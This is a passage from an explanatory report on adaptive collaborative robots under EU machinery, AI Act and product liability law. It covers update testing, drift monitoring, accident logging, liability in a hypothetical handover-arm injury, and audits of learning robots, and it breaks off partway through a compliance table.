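2. **Train offline.** The supplier trains the new version on a separate computer while the arm continues to use the approved one.
3. **Compare.** Engineers run both versions on the same test images and list every person whom only one of them found.
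4. **Test in simulation.** The complete control software, including the speed control and safety filter, replays earlier faults and a large set of approaches by simulated people.
5. **Test on hardware.** Engineers repeat critical approaches with a dummy and measure detection times and stopping distances, because a slower network needs a longer protective distance.
6. **Release to one cell.** The new version first runs alongside the approved one without controlling the arm. After the necessary approvals, it takes over in that cell, initially at a reduced speed.
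7. **Monitor.** The supplier compares missed detections and unnecessary stops with the old version's record before it updates other cells.
8. **Roll back.** If the results cross a limit set beforehand, the arm stops safely and an engineer restores the approved version.

The comparison should cover individual failures as well as the total. If the new version finds 15 people whom the old one missed but misses 12 whom the old one found, it detects three more people overall, yet all 12 new misses could be kneeling workers. Separate pass marks for posture, clothing and lighting would reveal this.

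Engineers should compare each new version with the one that went through the full assessment, not just with the latest release. If each monthly version is allowed to miss 5% more people than the one before, the miss rate could be about 80% higher after a year.

A trial in one cell can take many shifts to show that a new detector is less reliable than the old one. Suppose the old detector loses track of somebody in one handover in 1,000, as measured by a pressure mat, and the new one does so twice as often. Over 20 shifts, or 9,600 handovers, we would expect about 10 losses with the old detector and 19 with the new one. If the supplier investigates at 16 or more, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the doubled rate, and a 4% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed. Five shifts would produce only about two losses with the old detector or five with the new one, too few to tell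 them apart reliably.

A rollback works only if it restores the old network together with its settings, such as error margins and cut-off scores. An engineer should test the rollback before the release, because a new camera or gripper may not work with the old software. If the old version has a known dangerous fault, the arm should stay stopped or run at a speed that is safe without the detector.

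*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends saving versions of a system's state at defined intervals and setting thresholds at which drift triggers a reassessment. Without saved states that engineers can replay, a provider cannot tell normal variation from drift. The paper is about software agents, but the advice also suits the handover arm's stored settings.

### Monitoring and the "distance" from approval

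Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale and evaluate whether they continue to comply. Until the delegated acts add this duty to the Machinery Regulation, that Regulation requires less monitoring. Manufacturers must test samples of machines on the market and keep a register of complaints only where appropriate or necessary. The EU's Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead requires guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

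Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, propose to monitor compliance continuously by measuring how far a robot has moved from its approved state. They call the set of approved states B and the robot's observed state at time t S(t). The distance between them is

Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, for all b in B

or, in words, the distance from the robot's present state to the nearest approved one. If the approved handover heights run from 0.9 to 1.2 metres, a stored height of 1.1 metres gives a distance of zero and a height of 1.26 metres gives 6 centimetres.

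When the distance exceeds a set tolerance, the system automatically restricts what the robot may do, and only people can remove the restriction. In the handover cell, a confirmed rise in lost detections could immediately halve the arm's top speed, and an engineer would have to approve a return to full speed. The proposal also separates withdrawing permission from physically stopping the robot, because a robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient could cause the injury the rule was meant to prevent.

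If the robot's surroundings change but the robot does not, Eide and Holt call for a new certification or a revision of the permitted conditions. New uniforms or brighter lamps in the assembly hall could make the detector's approval unreliable even though its software is the same. A suspended robot can return to full operation once people have confirmed its actions for a period and it has undergone a supervised trial and an audit. Without this process, operators would have a reason to hide faults.

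The paper includes no tests on real or simulated robots, no false alarm rates and no validated thresholds. Eide and Holt acknowledge these gaps and ask others for data. They also acknowledge that the distance is not really a single number, and they do not specify how to combine, for example, centimetres of drift with a rate of missed detections. Their company, Wybe Labs, develops the certification schemes on which the proposal relies. Tests by Römer and colleagues provide some support for fixed limits around a learned controller, but nobody has yet shown that the proposed drift measurements would reveal danger in time.

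Eide and Holt's earlier paper, *ARC* (2026), allows less autonomy to robots that learn on site than to robots with frozen models or reviewed updates. It allows even less to robots that learn as a fleet, unless each site controls its own updates. *ARC* also suggests that certain robots in institutions such as care homes complete at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before they get full status. A 400-hour trial could then include only one intervention, but a robot that needed exactly one could still have a true rate as high as about 1.2 per 100 hours, at 95% confidence, which is almost five times the target. The paper describes its thresholds as proposals, and it would take a much longer trial to show convincingly that a robot meets this one.

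### Who becomes the manufacturer

Under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation, whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine, or for the affected machine if it is part of a larger assembly. They must prepare the technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment and declare on their own responsibility that the machine complies.

For the handover cell, the result depends on who makes the change:

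- **Workers** who teach the arm within the integrator's limits do not change anyone's role, because the integrator planned for this.
- **An employer** that retrains the detector on its own images becomes the manufacturer if the retraining is a substantial modification.
- **The integrator** is already the manufacturer of the cell and remains responsible for the updates it planned. If it retrains a cell that another firm built, the same rule applies to it as to the employer.
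- **A vision supplier** that sends an update over the internet could become the manufacturer of the affected machine if nobody had planned for the update and it is a substantial modification. The integrator should therefore require by contract that no update takes effect without its approval.

Importers and distributors face a stricter rule. Under Article 17, they count as manufacturers if they modify a product so that its compliance "might be affected", even if the modification requires no new protective device. A distributor that retrains a robot arm for a customer could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties, even though the customer would not if it did the same work itself.

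An employer that becomes the manufacturer may struggle to get the information it needs. The AI Act, as amended in July, requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. This duty does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery, so an employer that intends to retrain a detector should have the purchase contract guarantee the same information and access.

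Article 18 is also hard to apply when the robot changes itself, because it refers to a "natural or legal person" who carries out the modification, and no person chose the new setting. If faulty software lets the arm learn a speed above its limit, the manufacturer is the most plausible party to hold responsible, since the control system should have prevented this. It would make little sense to blame the worker whose handovers supplied the data.

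### Whether online learning remains practical

If every change needed an assessment, a robot arguably could not learn online. Even at five minutes each, reviewing one shift's changes to the handover arm would take an engineer 40 hours. The usual proposal is for the integrator to approve bounds once and let the robot learn freely inside them.

The reply is convincing for handover settings, because the integrator can test the extremes once. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment, but broad bounds can take up more space. With fixed safety fields, a higher speed limit lengthens the protective distance even for workers whose robot arm never learns to move that fast. Narrower bounds reduce that distance but also limit what the robot can learn.

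Bounds are much less useful for the person detector, because limits on its network parameters would not show which people it will miss, so each version needs its own tests. Showing a 99.99% detection rate requires 30,000 approaches without a miss. At one approach a minute, this would take a single test cell 62 eight-hour shifts, while ten cells could finish in just over six. Such testing is feasible for a few releases a year, but not for a detector that changes during a shift.

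*AI Agents Under EU Law* is even stricter about software agents, arguing that firms cannot currently place high-risk ones on the EU market if their behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. Banning online learning in the handover cell's detector would sacrifice little, because improvements to it can wait for the next tested release. Fast adaptation matters more in the arm, since workers benefit when it adjusts to their height and pace within minutes.

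## Records, accident investigation and liability

A robot arm that adapts within minutes may behave differently by the time someone inspects it after an accident. If nobody recorded its earlier settings, investigators have to rely on witnesses and guess what the arm had learned.

### What the law makes a robot record

Under the Machinery Regulation, in EUR-Lex's consolidated text, all control systems must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. Self-evolving machines must also record how their software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions. The AI Act requires event logs for high-risk systems. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, these logs must help firms identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

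| Rule | What the log covers | How long | Applies to robot cells from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, all control systems | Interventions and new versions of safety software | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Safety-related decisions | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Events over the system's lifetime | At least six months | 2 August 2028 at the latest, through delegated acts |

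The one-year rule appears to cover the handover cell's person detector even if the detector is frozen, because the cell as a whole counts as self-evolving.

The settings themselves are less well covered. They don't normally perform a safety function, so the one-year rule doesn't apply to them. The Regulation's separate rule on evidence of software and configuration changes sets no retention period. An integrator might also argue that a setting the arm changed by itself is not an "intervention". Firms have more freedom to delete the learned pace than any other record, even though it could be the best explanation for an accident.

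According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the cell stores its logs on the employer's server, the integrator may have none to keep, and EU machinery law does not require the employer to keep them.

### Records for inspectors, not for the injured

Both machinery records serve "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation therefore gives an injured worker no right to them.

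It is less clear whether "exclusively" also prevents a court from using the records. On a strict reading, the integrator would have to refuse access to everyone except the authority, which would at least stop managers from using the logs to rate workers. On a looser reading, the word only gives the purpose of the duty, and other laws can still require disclosure. The looser reading seems more plausible. EU liability law requires defendants to disclose relevant evidence and makes no exception for these records, and it would be strange to withhold a machine's safety log from a court deciding why the machine hurt somebody. But the Regulation does not apply until January 2027, so no court has settled the point.

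Under the GDPR, a worker can ask for their personal data, which may include video and a handover profile. *Physical AI*, an article by the law firm CMS, identifies the EU's Data Act as another route, since it gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. In a factory, however, the user is normally the employer, so the worker would need the employer's help to get that data.

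An injured worker generally has three years to start a product liability claim, but the firm may delete the record of safety decisions after one year. A worker who sues after 14 months could find that the firm has lawfully deleted the most useful evidence. The employer should copy all the logs on the day of the accident, and the worker or a union representative should ask for this in writing.

### A flight recorder for robots

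Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, propose a data recorder, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, for robots that interact with people. They call it "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy such robots without one. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's movements. When its storage is full, it overwrites the oldest records.

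The draft standard includes fields for commanded and actual joint positions, sensor readings, camera images, and a decision code with a reason, but nearly all of them are optional. Apart from a checksum and the details that identify each record, the only required operational field is the time on the robot's clock, so a recorder could comply without storing any sensor readings.

The draft also predates most interest in robots that learn on the job, and it lacks some of what investigators would need for one.

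| Needed to reconstruct a movement | Why investigators need it | Place in the draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the detector, controller and safety filter | To replay the recorded input on the right software | One optional version number for the whole robot |
| Sensor input | To check whether the person was visible | Optional images and readings |
| Learned settings, and the handovers that changed them | To separate what the integrator set from what the arm learned | Only in fields that manufacturers define themselves |
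| The learned command and the filter's output | To see whether the filter intervened | Commanded and actual positions, but not the command before filtering |
| Human commands | To know who stopped, reset or taught the arm, and when | Typed commands only |

The draft keeps the version number in a single general record, so an update would overwrite the old number even though operating records from before the update might still be in storage. An adaptive robot needs a separate log of every change, or a version number in each record. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* also recommends giving each set of training data and each training run its own identifier. Engineers could then trace a detector that misses kneeling workers back to the images it learned from.

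The proposed checksum is "non-cryptographic". It detects accidental damage but not deliberate editing, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum. If a log might be used to decide who pays compensation, it should have a digital signature, or someone outside the firm should hold a copy.

Recording frequency also matters. In the earlier example of an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second, 0.4 seconds passed between detection and contact. A recorder that writes once a second has a 40% chance of making a record in that time, while one that writes 100 times a second makes about 40.

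At that rate, a hundred values of four bytes each take up only about 1.2 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift. Video at 25 images a second and 100 kilobytes per image takes up 72 gigabytes per shift, or about 16 terabytes over 220 shifts. Workers may also reasonably object to a year of footage. The cell could instead save video from the minute before and after each unusual event and delete the rest.

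The integrator has to choose carefully which events trigger saving video. If only a stop does, no video will be saved when a detector misses somebody, because the arm doesn't stop. A sudden force in the joints, an emergency stop or a press of the worker's reset button should also trigger saving.

### Staged accidents

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) announced a series of staged accidents to test such recorders, using real robots and volunteers acting as victims, witnesses and investigators. The planned settings were assisted living, educational toys and autonomous vehicles. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later staged accident in the programme, which involved a powered exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps people lift.

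In the story that volunteers acted out in Bristol, a warehouse worker called Paul scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Paul goes back to lifting boxes without waiting for a supervisor, and a box falls on his face and knocks him out. Paul says his exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from raising his hands. His manager suspects that he was upset and made a wrong movement.

Two volunteer investigators, who didn't know the script, interviewed everybody and then read the recorder's data. All the values had dropped to zero at the time of the accident, so the investigators concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They also found that Paul had broken the firm's safety rules by working alone.

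The investigators had less success with the scuffle. The colleague claimed that Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him. The recorder showed no arm movement at that time, but a real fault on the day had stopped it from recording the muscle sensor data, so they could not be confident. The recorder also stored its 12 values only once a second, which is slow for recording a push.

The exercise shows how a log can correct a plausible story about human error, but it is weak evidence of how well recorders work after real accidents. The team had scripted both the power loss and the manager's suspicion, and a total loss of power is among the easiest causes to spot. A pace that rose by half during one morning would be harder to find. Zeros in the log can also come from a broken connection, so a recorder should have its own power supply and monitor its links to the sensors.

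The investigators recommended that people keep a minimum distance from the wearer and that a manager's instruction to suspend work be mandatory. Their other two recommendations were a fail-safe design that cannot freeze under load and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

### What accident figures show

Public figures on robot accidents are sparse. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched American records of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots. The count gives little information about collaborative robots, which were rare for most of that period, and it excludes nonfatal injuries.

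*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) refers to several reports that industrial injuries increased after AI-controlled robots were introduced, but gives no figures. Even a well-documented increase would need careful interpretation, because injuries could rise when people work faster to keep up with a robot, without the robot touching anyone. The exoskeleton study states that accidents are much more likely with social robots than with industrial ones, but bases this on the lack of safety cages, not on a count of accidents.

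European accident data may improve slowly. Under the Machinery Regulation, member states had to supply information on accidents and serious "close calls" by July 2025, and must do so again by July 2030 and every five years after that. The requirement covers the machine categories in Annex I, including self-evolving safety functions. It covers ordinary collaborative cells only if a member state is concerned about their absence from the list.

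A useful register would also need to include the number of cells of each kind and their hours of use. Suppose ordinary handover cells injure one worker a year per 1,000 cells and adaptive cells injure two. One year of records from 1,000 cells of each kind would not be enough to distinguish that difference from chance.

### Reporting a serious incident

Incident reports could fill part of this gap. *Article 73* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it finds a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if somebody died, but it may send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

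Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This rule is sensible but doesn't quite fit a robot that learns. The handover arm changes its settings after every handover, so just restarting production could erase the evidence. The integrator should therefore design the cell to save all its settings and stop learning as soon as it registers a collision. The reset button must also save the current settings before it restores the approved ones.

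The incident-reporting duties in Article 73 of the EU AI Act may not apply to machinery until August 2028, and even then they may not cover every injury that involves learning. An injury caused by a missed detection could be reportable if the detector is high-risk, but one caused by a pace the robot learned might not be, because the pace software probably isn't high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, nearly two months after the Article 73 deadline for the guidance.

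In the meantime, employers report workplace accidents under national law, and manufacturers must warn the authorities about dangerous machines. An ordinary accident form may have no field for which model version was running or what the robot had recently learned, but an employer can add both to the report without waiting for 2028.

### A broken wrist

Suppose an integrator delivers the handover cell in March 2027. It has set the protective distance at 1.09 metres, enough for an arm moving at up to 1.0 metre per second, but has mistakenly let the learning software store speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second.

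One morning, a worker in a hurry keeps reaching for parts early. The software records this as a preference for 1.6 metres per second. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored speed climbs from 1.0 to 1.5 in eight handovers, or about eight minutes. Later, the worker steps quickly towards the bench and puts out a hand. The detector registers the worker at 1.09 metres and the arm brakes, but is still moving at 0.5 metres per second when the bracket breaks the worker's wrist by pinning it against the bench. That speed is more than twice the limit calculated earlier for a trapped hand.

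A complete log makes the cause fairly easy to find. It records the eight speed changes, the correct detection, the stop command 0.1 seconds later and the contact 0.3 seconds after that. The detector and the brakes worked, but nothing stopped the software from learning a speed too high for the protective distance.

The one-year rule may cover only the detector's decisions. If those were the only records of the same accident, they would show that the cell detected the worker and, by its own calculation, ordered a stop in time. An investigator could easily conclude that the worker had walked into a robot that was already braking.

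### The claim against the manufacturers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction set that date, which is a day earlier than the one often given. The cell falls under the new rules, but if the arm's maker sold the bare arm before then, the 1985 directive still governs a claim against that maker.

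The worker need only prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, not that anybody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software counts as a product, and a court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

The recitals are more direct than the articles, though they explain the law and don't bind courts in the same way. According to the pre-publication text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

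Proving a defect in a learning system could still be expensive. The Directive therefore requires courts to presume a defect in four situations, though the defendant can always try to rebut the presumption.

| When a court presumes a defect | Example from the handover cell |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The integrator withholds its log of learned speeds |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The arm learns a speed that makes its movements hazardous |
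| The product obviously malfunctions in normal use | The arm swings into somebody who is standing still |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect is likely | Nobody can explain why the network missed a worker |

For the broken wrist, the simplest route is to show a breach of a safety rule, because the Machinery Regulation forbids learned changes that could create a hazardous situation. For an unexplained missed detection, the worker would probably rely on excessive difficulty of proof. The recitals list machine learning as a source of such difficulty and say that the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

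Missing records can also help the worker. Under the recitals, a product without legally required logging breaks a mandatory safety rule and is therefore presumed defective. This partly addresses the trade unions' concern about machines that leave no trace of what went wrong. Disclosure can include documents the defendant creates for the case, such as a readable timeline made from raw data.

The presumption about disclosure applies only to evidence that the defendant has. If the employer holds the logs, the worker must rely on national rules on evidence from third parties, which the Directive does not change. The worker faces the same difficulty if the integrator lawfully deleted its copy after a year.

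#### Integrator, arm maker and vision supplier

The integrator is the obvious defendant, because it manufactured the cell. A defence that the defect arose after delivery, when the arm learned to move faster, should fail because the speed limit was missing from the start. The defence would also be weak if the software had been safe at delivery and learned something dangerous later, because manufacturers cannot use it for defects in software within their control. Under the recitals, this software includes machine-learning algorithms. A product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates for it.

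The arm's maker is liable only if the arm itself was defective. Here the arm carried out its commands correctly, and its maker could also argue that any defect came from the design of the cell. The vision supplier also has a strong defence, because its detector worked. If the detector had missed the worker, the supplier would face a stricter test, since courts must consider whether a product made to prevent harm failed to do so.

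If more than one firm is liable, the worker can demand full compensation from any of them, and the firms then divide the cost. As an exception, a small software supplier can agree with the integrator in advance that the integrator won't recover the money from the supplier.

Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence. The defence wouldn't help here, because engineers know that a faster arm needs more room to stop. It might help a vision supplier whose network failed in a way that no known test would have revealed, which is probably the weakest point in the worker's protection.

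#### Did the worker cause the accident?

A court can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, so the integrator may point out that the worker hurried and taught the arm to speed up. But reaching for parts early is ordinary use of a machine that adapts to its user. Under the recitals, a lapse of concentration at a machine is also foreseeable, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. An instruction in the manual not to rush would therefore give the integrator little protection.

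If a colleague had taught the arm the higher speed under a shared login, the integrator's position would be worse. The acts of third parties don't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

### The employer and accident insurance

The Directive applies to the employer only if the employer built the cell for its own use or became its manufacturer through a substantial modification. In many countries, the worker instead receives workers' compensation, which is insurance that pays regardless of fault. In Germany, for example, it covers treatment and part of the lost earnings, and in return the worker generally can't sue the employer unless the employer acted intentionally. This insurance doesn't cover pain and suffering, so a claim against the integrator can still be worthwhile.

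The Directive leaves such schemes in place and allows an insurer that has taken over the worker's rights to bring the claim. The insurer's right to claim could matter more in practice than some of the presumptions, because an accident insurer has engineers and lawyers and sees many similar accidents. If it finds the same missing speed limit in other cells of the same series, a court may treat this cell as defective without examining it separately.

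The EU also planned an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. As CMS notes, the EU withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The worker with the broken wrist loses little from the withdrawal, since the claim against the integrator doesn't depend on fault. The withdrawal would matter more if the cell had no defect and the employer had ignored weeks of complaints that the robot was coming too close. A claim against the employer now depends entirely on national law, which may bar it because the worker already has accident insurance.

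### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does because they could foresee and control it. A learning machine's behavior depends partly on what happens to it after it is sold, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control it. Matthias concluded that it would therefore be unjust to hold either responsible, and that the machine can't be held responsible in their place.

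Mahler recalls that the European Parliament questioned in 2017 whether increasingly autonomous robots were still mere tools, and thought this raised questions about liability. Perlo and colleagues call for new liability frameworks, giving the hypothetical example of a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. The law firm CMS asks what counts as a defect in a product that keeps changing, and how long its manufacturer must monitor it.

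One reply is that the law can compensate injured people without settling who is to blame. Product liability doesn't require the integrator to have foreseen the exact speed a worker would teach the arm. But this answers only part of Matthias's argument, which is about moral responsibility. Product liability also doesn't cover injuries from products that are not defective, and disciplinary or criminal cases still generally require that somebody did something wrong.

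A better reply is that people can foresee kinds of behaviour without foreseeing each instance. The integrator could easily have known that somebody would speed up the arm, even without knowing who, and could have set a limit. The people who decided to release a machine whose learning has no safe limits can answer for that decision, which largely closes the gap in responsibility for the learned pace.

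The person detector is a harder case because nobody can predict which worker a neural network will miss. The supplier can still measure how often it misses people, and the integrator can decide whether that rate is acceptable beside a moving arm. If they never measured it, they are responsible for that omission. But if they measured it well, told the employer and added a second sensor, and the detector still missed somebody, it is hard to identify anyone who did wrong. The same is true of many accidents with ordinary machines, which is partly why insurance exists.

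Responsibility can also be diluted because many people share it. The supplier chose the training images, the integrator chose the limits, an engineer approved the settings and a manager set the production target. Each may have acted reasonably with the information available. Holding each liable firm responsible for the full damage gets the worker compensated, but the firms need an investigation of all these decisions to learn what to change.

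### Blame for the nearest worker

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, argues that blame often falls on the wrong person rather than on no one. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, so they don't show how often this happens among people who work with collaborative robots.

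The conditions for it are present at the handover bench. The worker is the last person who could have pressed the stop button, and a manager who arrives after the accident sees a worker who hurried and a robot that braked. In the exoskeleton exercise, the manager's theory about Paul's nerves seemed just as plausible until somebody read the data.

Records can protect workers from unfair blame, but they can also contribute to it. A log may record every login, early reach and late button press to the millisecond, but omit the production target and the meeting where somebody decided to skip a test. Investigators who read only the log will therefore find many errors by operators and few by managers.

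Before investigators write that the worker failed to stop the arm, they should calculate how long the worker had to do so, which was only 0.05 seconds in the earlier example. They should also ask for the risk assessment, earlier complaints and the approval of the learned settings, and compare their dates with the log.

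## Auditing an adaptive robot in practice

An auditor compares a robot and its documents with a set of requirements to find missing limits, tests and records before anyone is hurt. A few years ago, auditing robots that learn was little more than a proposal. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, suggested writing down what a robot must do, varying its surroundings and tasks in a controlled way, and checking whether it still meets the specification. People would have to help judge what is safe, because they can rarely express everything they want in a single objective.

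### Robots in hospital ventilation systems

The most relevant audit so far concerns robots that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. In *Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act*, Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt (2026) built an audit framework from the AI Act's requirements and tested it on these robots. They turned duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into concrete audit criteria across the robot's lifecycle. For the handover arm, a usable criterion would be that workers from the actual shift can restore the approved settings within five seconds, since "people can oversee the arm" is too vague to check.

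The hospital robots use reinforcement learning, in which software tries movements, receives a score for each attempt and gradually changes its policy to score higher. Developers usually run much of this training in simulation, where a robot can fail thousands of times without breaking anything.

Lucaj and colleagues found that existing audit methods, which were mainly for software and supervised learning, are insufficient for adaptive robots. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers, so an auditor of a person detector can count its mistakes on labelled images. A learned movement has no known correct answer to compare it with, so the auditor has to judge the whole path and its effects. Much of the available evidence comes from simulation, and Lucaj and colleagues conclude that it does not guarantee safety in the real world.

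For example, suppose the handover arm's simulator assumes that the arm stops in 0.3 seconds, but worn brakes need 0.4. With the figures used earlier, the arm needs a protective distance of 1.30 metres instead of 1.09. A million simulated approaches at 1.09 metres would all look safe because they all use the same wrong stopping time.

An outside auditor who uses the developer's simulator inherits this mistake. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI systems that help audit other AI systems and proposes that auditors disclose whether their tools share a technical basis with the system they are auditing.

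Simulation remains useful if someone checks it against the real robot. The integrator could run 200 approaches in the simulator, then repeat them on the real arm with a dummy. If the real arm gets as much as 4 centimetres closer than the simulated one, the simulated results need at least 4 centimetres of extra margin. Yang and colleagues recommend a comparison for each site and configuration before a firm applies evidence from a pilot to a whole fleet.

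### What carries over to the handover cell

Lucaj and colleagues had to deal with responsibility shared among several parties, and adaptive robots raise almost the same problem. In the handover cell, the vision supplier has the training data, the integrator has the stopping distances and the employer has the logs, so an auditor who talks to only one of them will get an incomplete answer.

The person detector is opaque, as learned policies are, but the stored handover settings are not. The gap between simulation and reality also matters far less for those settings than it would if the arm learned its whole path in simulation, because the integrator can test the settings on the real arm.

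The hospital case offers little guidance on physical contact, because people aren't normally inside a ventilation duct while the robot cleans it. It also doesn't show how to audit a robot that adapts to a person's preferred pace or that a person can train by accident. An audit of the handover arm's current settings would be out of date within a minute, so the auditor has to examine the limits on its learning and try to make the arm exceed them.

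Lucaj and colleagues also dealt with the overlap between the AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and sector-specific rules. The July 2026 amendment changed that overlap, so although their criteria remain useful as engineering checks, a firm can't assume each one matches a current legal duty.

### ALTAI on a care robot

Lucaj and van der Smagt had already taken part in a trial of audits based on ALTAI, the EU expert group's questionnaire. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) sorts ALTAI's questions by stage of development, from specification through data and models to deployment. An auditor selects the relevant stages and gets the questions for them.

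One of the two pilots involved GARMI, a humanoid service robot that helps elderly people with daily activities and rehabilitation. The audit covered its vision module, which tracks the patient's body and analyses facial expressions. If the software detects pain, the robot stops the exercise and goes into standby. The project lead, a robotics researcher and the ethicists from an earlier assessment took part.

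The project team had done a lot of ethical analysis but had not yet produced enough records of its data and models for anyone to audit the whole system. Benbouzid and colleagues recommended standard documentation, version control and an explicit demonstration that the handling of faces, gestures and body data complies with the GDPR. These steps would improve the project's records, but the paper does not describe any resulting change to GARMI's perception or movement.

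The published findings also do not include how often the module misses an expression of pain, even though the exercise would continue after a miss. ALTAI includes questions about accuracy, but it has no pass mark, and a project at this stage may not have the data to answer them. A firm could complete the whole questionnaire for the handover cell and still not know whether the arm stops in time.

The other pilot, which did not involve a robot, shows what happens when an audit comes late. A supplier of the kind the car industry calls "first tier" had developed software that recommends settings for a complex safety component. Engineers choose one and apply it by hand. By the time of the audit, the product was close to market and the auditors could no longer access some of the data and models from its development.

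Benbouzid and colleagues found a weakness in oversight. The interface did not make clear how uncertain the recommendations were, and nobody logged which one the engineers chose. They suggested occasionally shuffling the ranked list to see whether engineers still picked the top entry. An employer could use the same test on the engineer who reviews the handover settings.

### Fifteen companies and a walking robot

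Most firms are at an earlier stage and want to know which rules apply to them. From November 2024 to December 2025, the research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the research campus ARENA2036 ran KIRR Real, a project funded by the German state of Baden-Württemberg. *Bringing AI legally compliant into practice* describes how the project examined 15 applications in fields such as manufacturing, humanoid robotics and healthcare. A law firm assigned each application to one of the AI Act's risk classes, and Fraunhofer IPA then reviewed the technical documentation and recommended improvements.

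Even companies with advanced AI needed help. They often considered only the law or only the technology, although the classification depended on details of both. They asked how much documentation was enough and when AI counted as part of a machine. Many also built on other firms' general-purpose models, which made it harder to supply evidence about training. The project's published results describe these obstacles but include no example of a robot that became safer because of the project.

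Innovation Sandbox for AI's *Autonomous inspection robots* (2025), from a Swiss project, covers a single robot in more detail. ANYmal, made by the company ANYbotics, is a four-legged robot that inspects industrial plants. It learned to walk by reinforcement learning and uses AI to avoid obstacles. Officials of the Canton of Zurich, legal researchers and the company compared two strategies for dealing with EU law.

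In one, ANYbotics would argue that its software is not high-risk because nobody can currently verify the safety of learned obstacle avoidance. On this reading, the software doesn't "ensure" a safety function and needs no notified body. This argument would reward manufacturers for being unable to show that their software works. It is defensible only if something else, such as a tested bumper, protects people. The project team itself considered the arguments against high-risk status not very robust.

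It recommended the other strategy, in which a notified body examines the on-board computer and the company checks the legs and housing itself. The team preferred examination of a single model to approval of the whole quality system, because approval involves unannounced audits. But ANYbotics updates its software every quarter and, according to the same document, examining a single model is time-consuming when updates are frequent, so unannounced audits may be less of a burden.

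The team also drew up a checklist of 20 AI Act duties and matched 14 of them to similar duties in the Machinery Regulation. Some of the matches are loose. The team paired accuracy and robustness with protection against corruption, which helps against tampering but doesn't show that a detector finds people. It paired human oversight with a rule for autonomous mobile machines, so a handover arm bolted to the floor would need a different basis for oversight.

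ANYbotics then prepared to introduce an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 with the Zurich firm Modulos. They identified ten risks and rated two, AI reliability and gaps in governance, as critical. They left out the standard's assessment of effects on society because industrial inspection has a limited context. That omission would be hard to justify at the handover bench, where a learned pace directly affects how people work.

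### The compliance file for the handover cell

Suppose again that an integrator delivers the handover cell in March 2027. The table below lists its main duties. "Now" means December 2026. A date shows when a duty is due to start applying, except for August 2028, which is the latest the duty is due to start. The law rarely specifies a test or a renewal interval, so most entries in the last three columns are proposals.

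The file also includes the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of connected products to design them securely, manage vulnerabilities and provide security updates. According to CMS, the Act's first duties started in September 2026 and the rest follow in December 2027.

| Duty | Status | Evidence | Who produces it | When to renew it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight:** people can stop and correct the arm | January 2027 | Timed tests of the stop and reset buttons in every mode | Integrator | After changes to controls or layout | A reset doesn't restore the approved settings |
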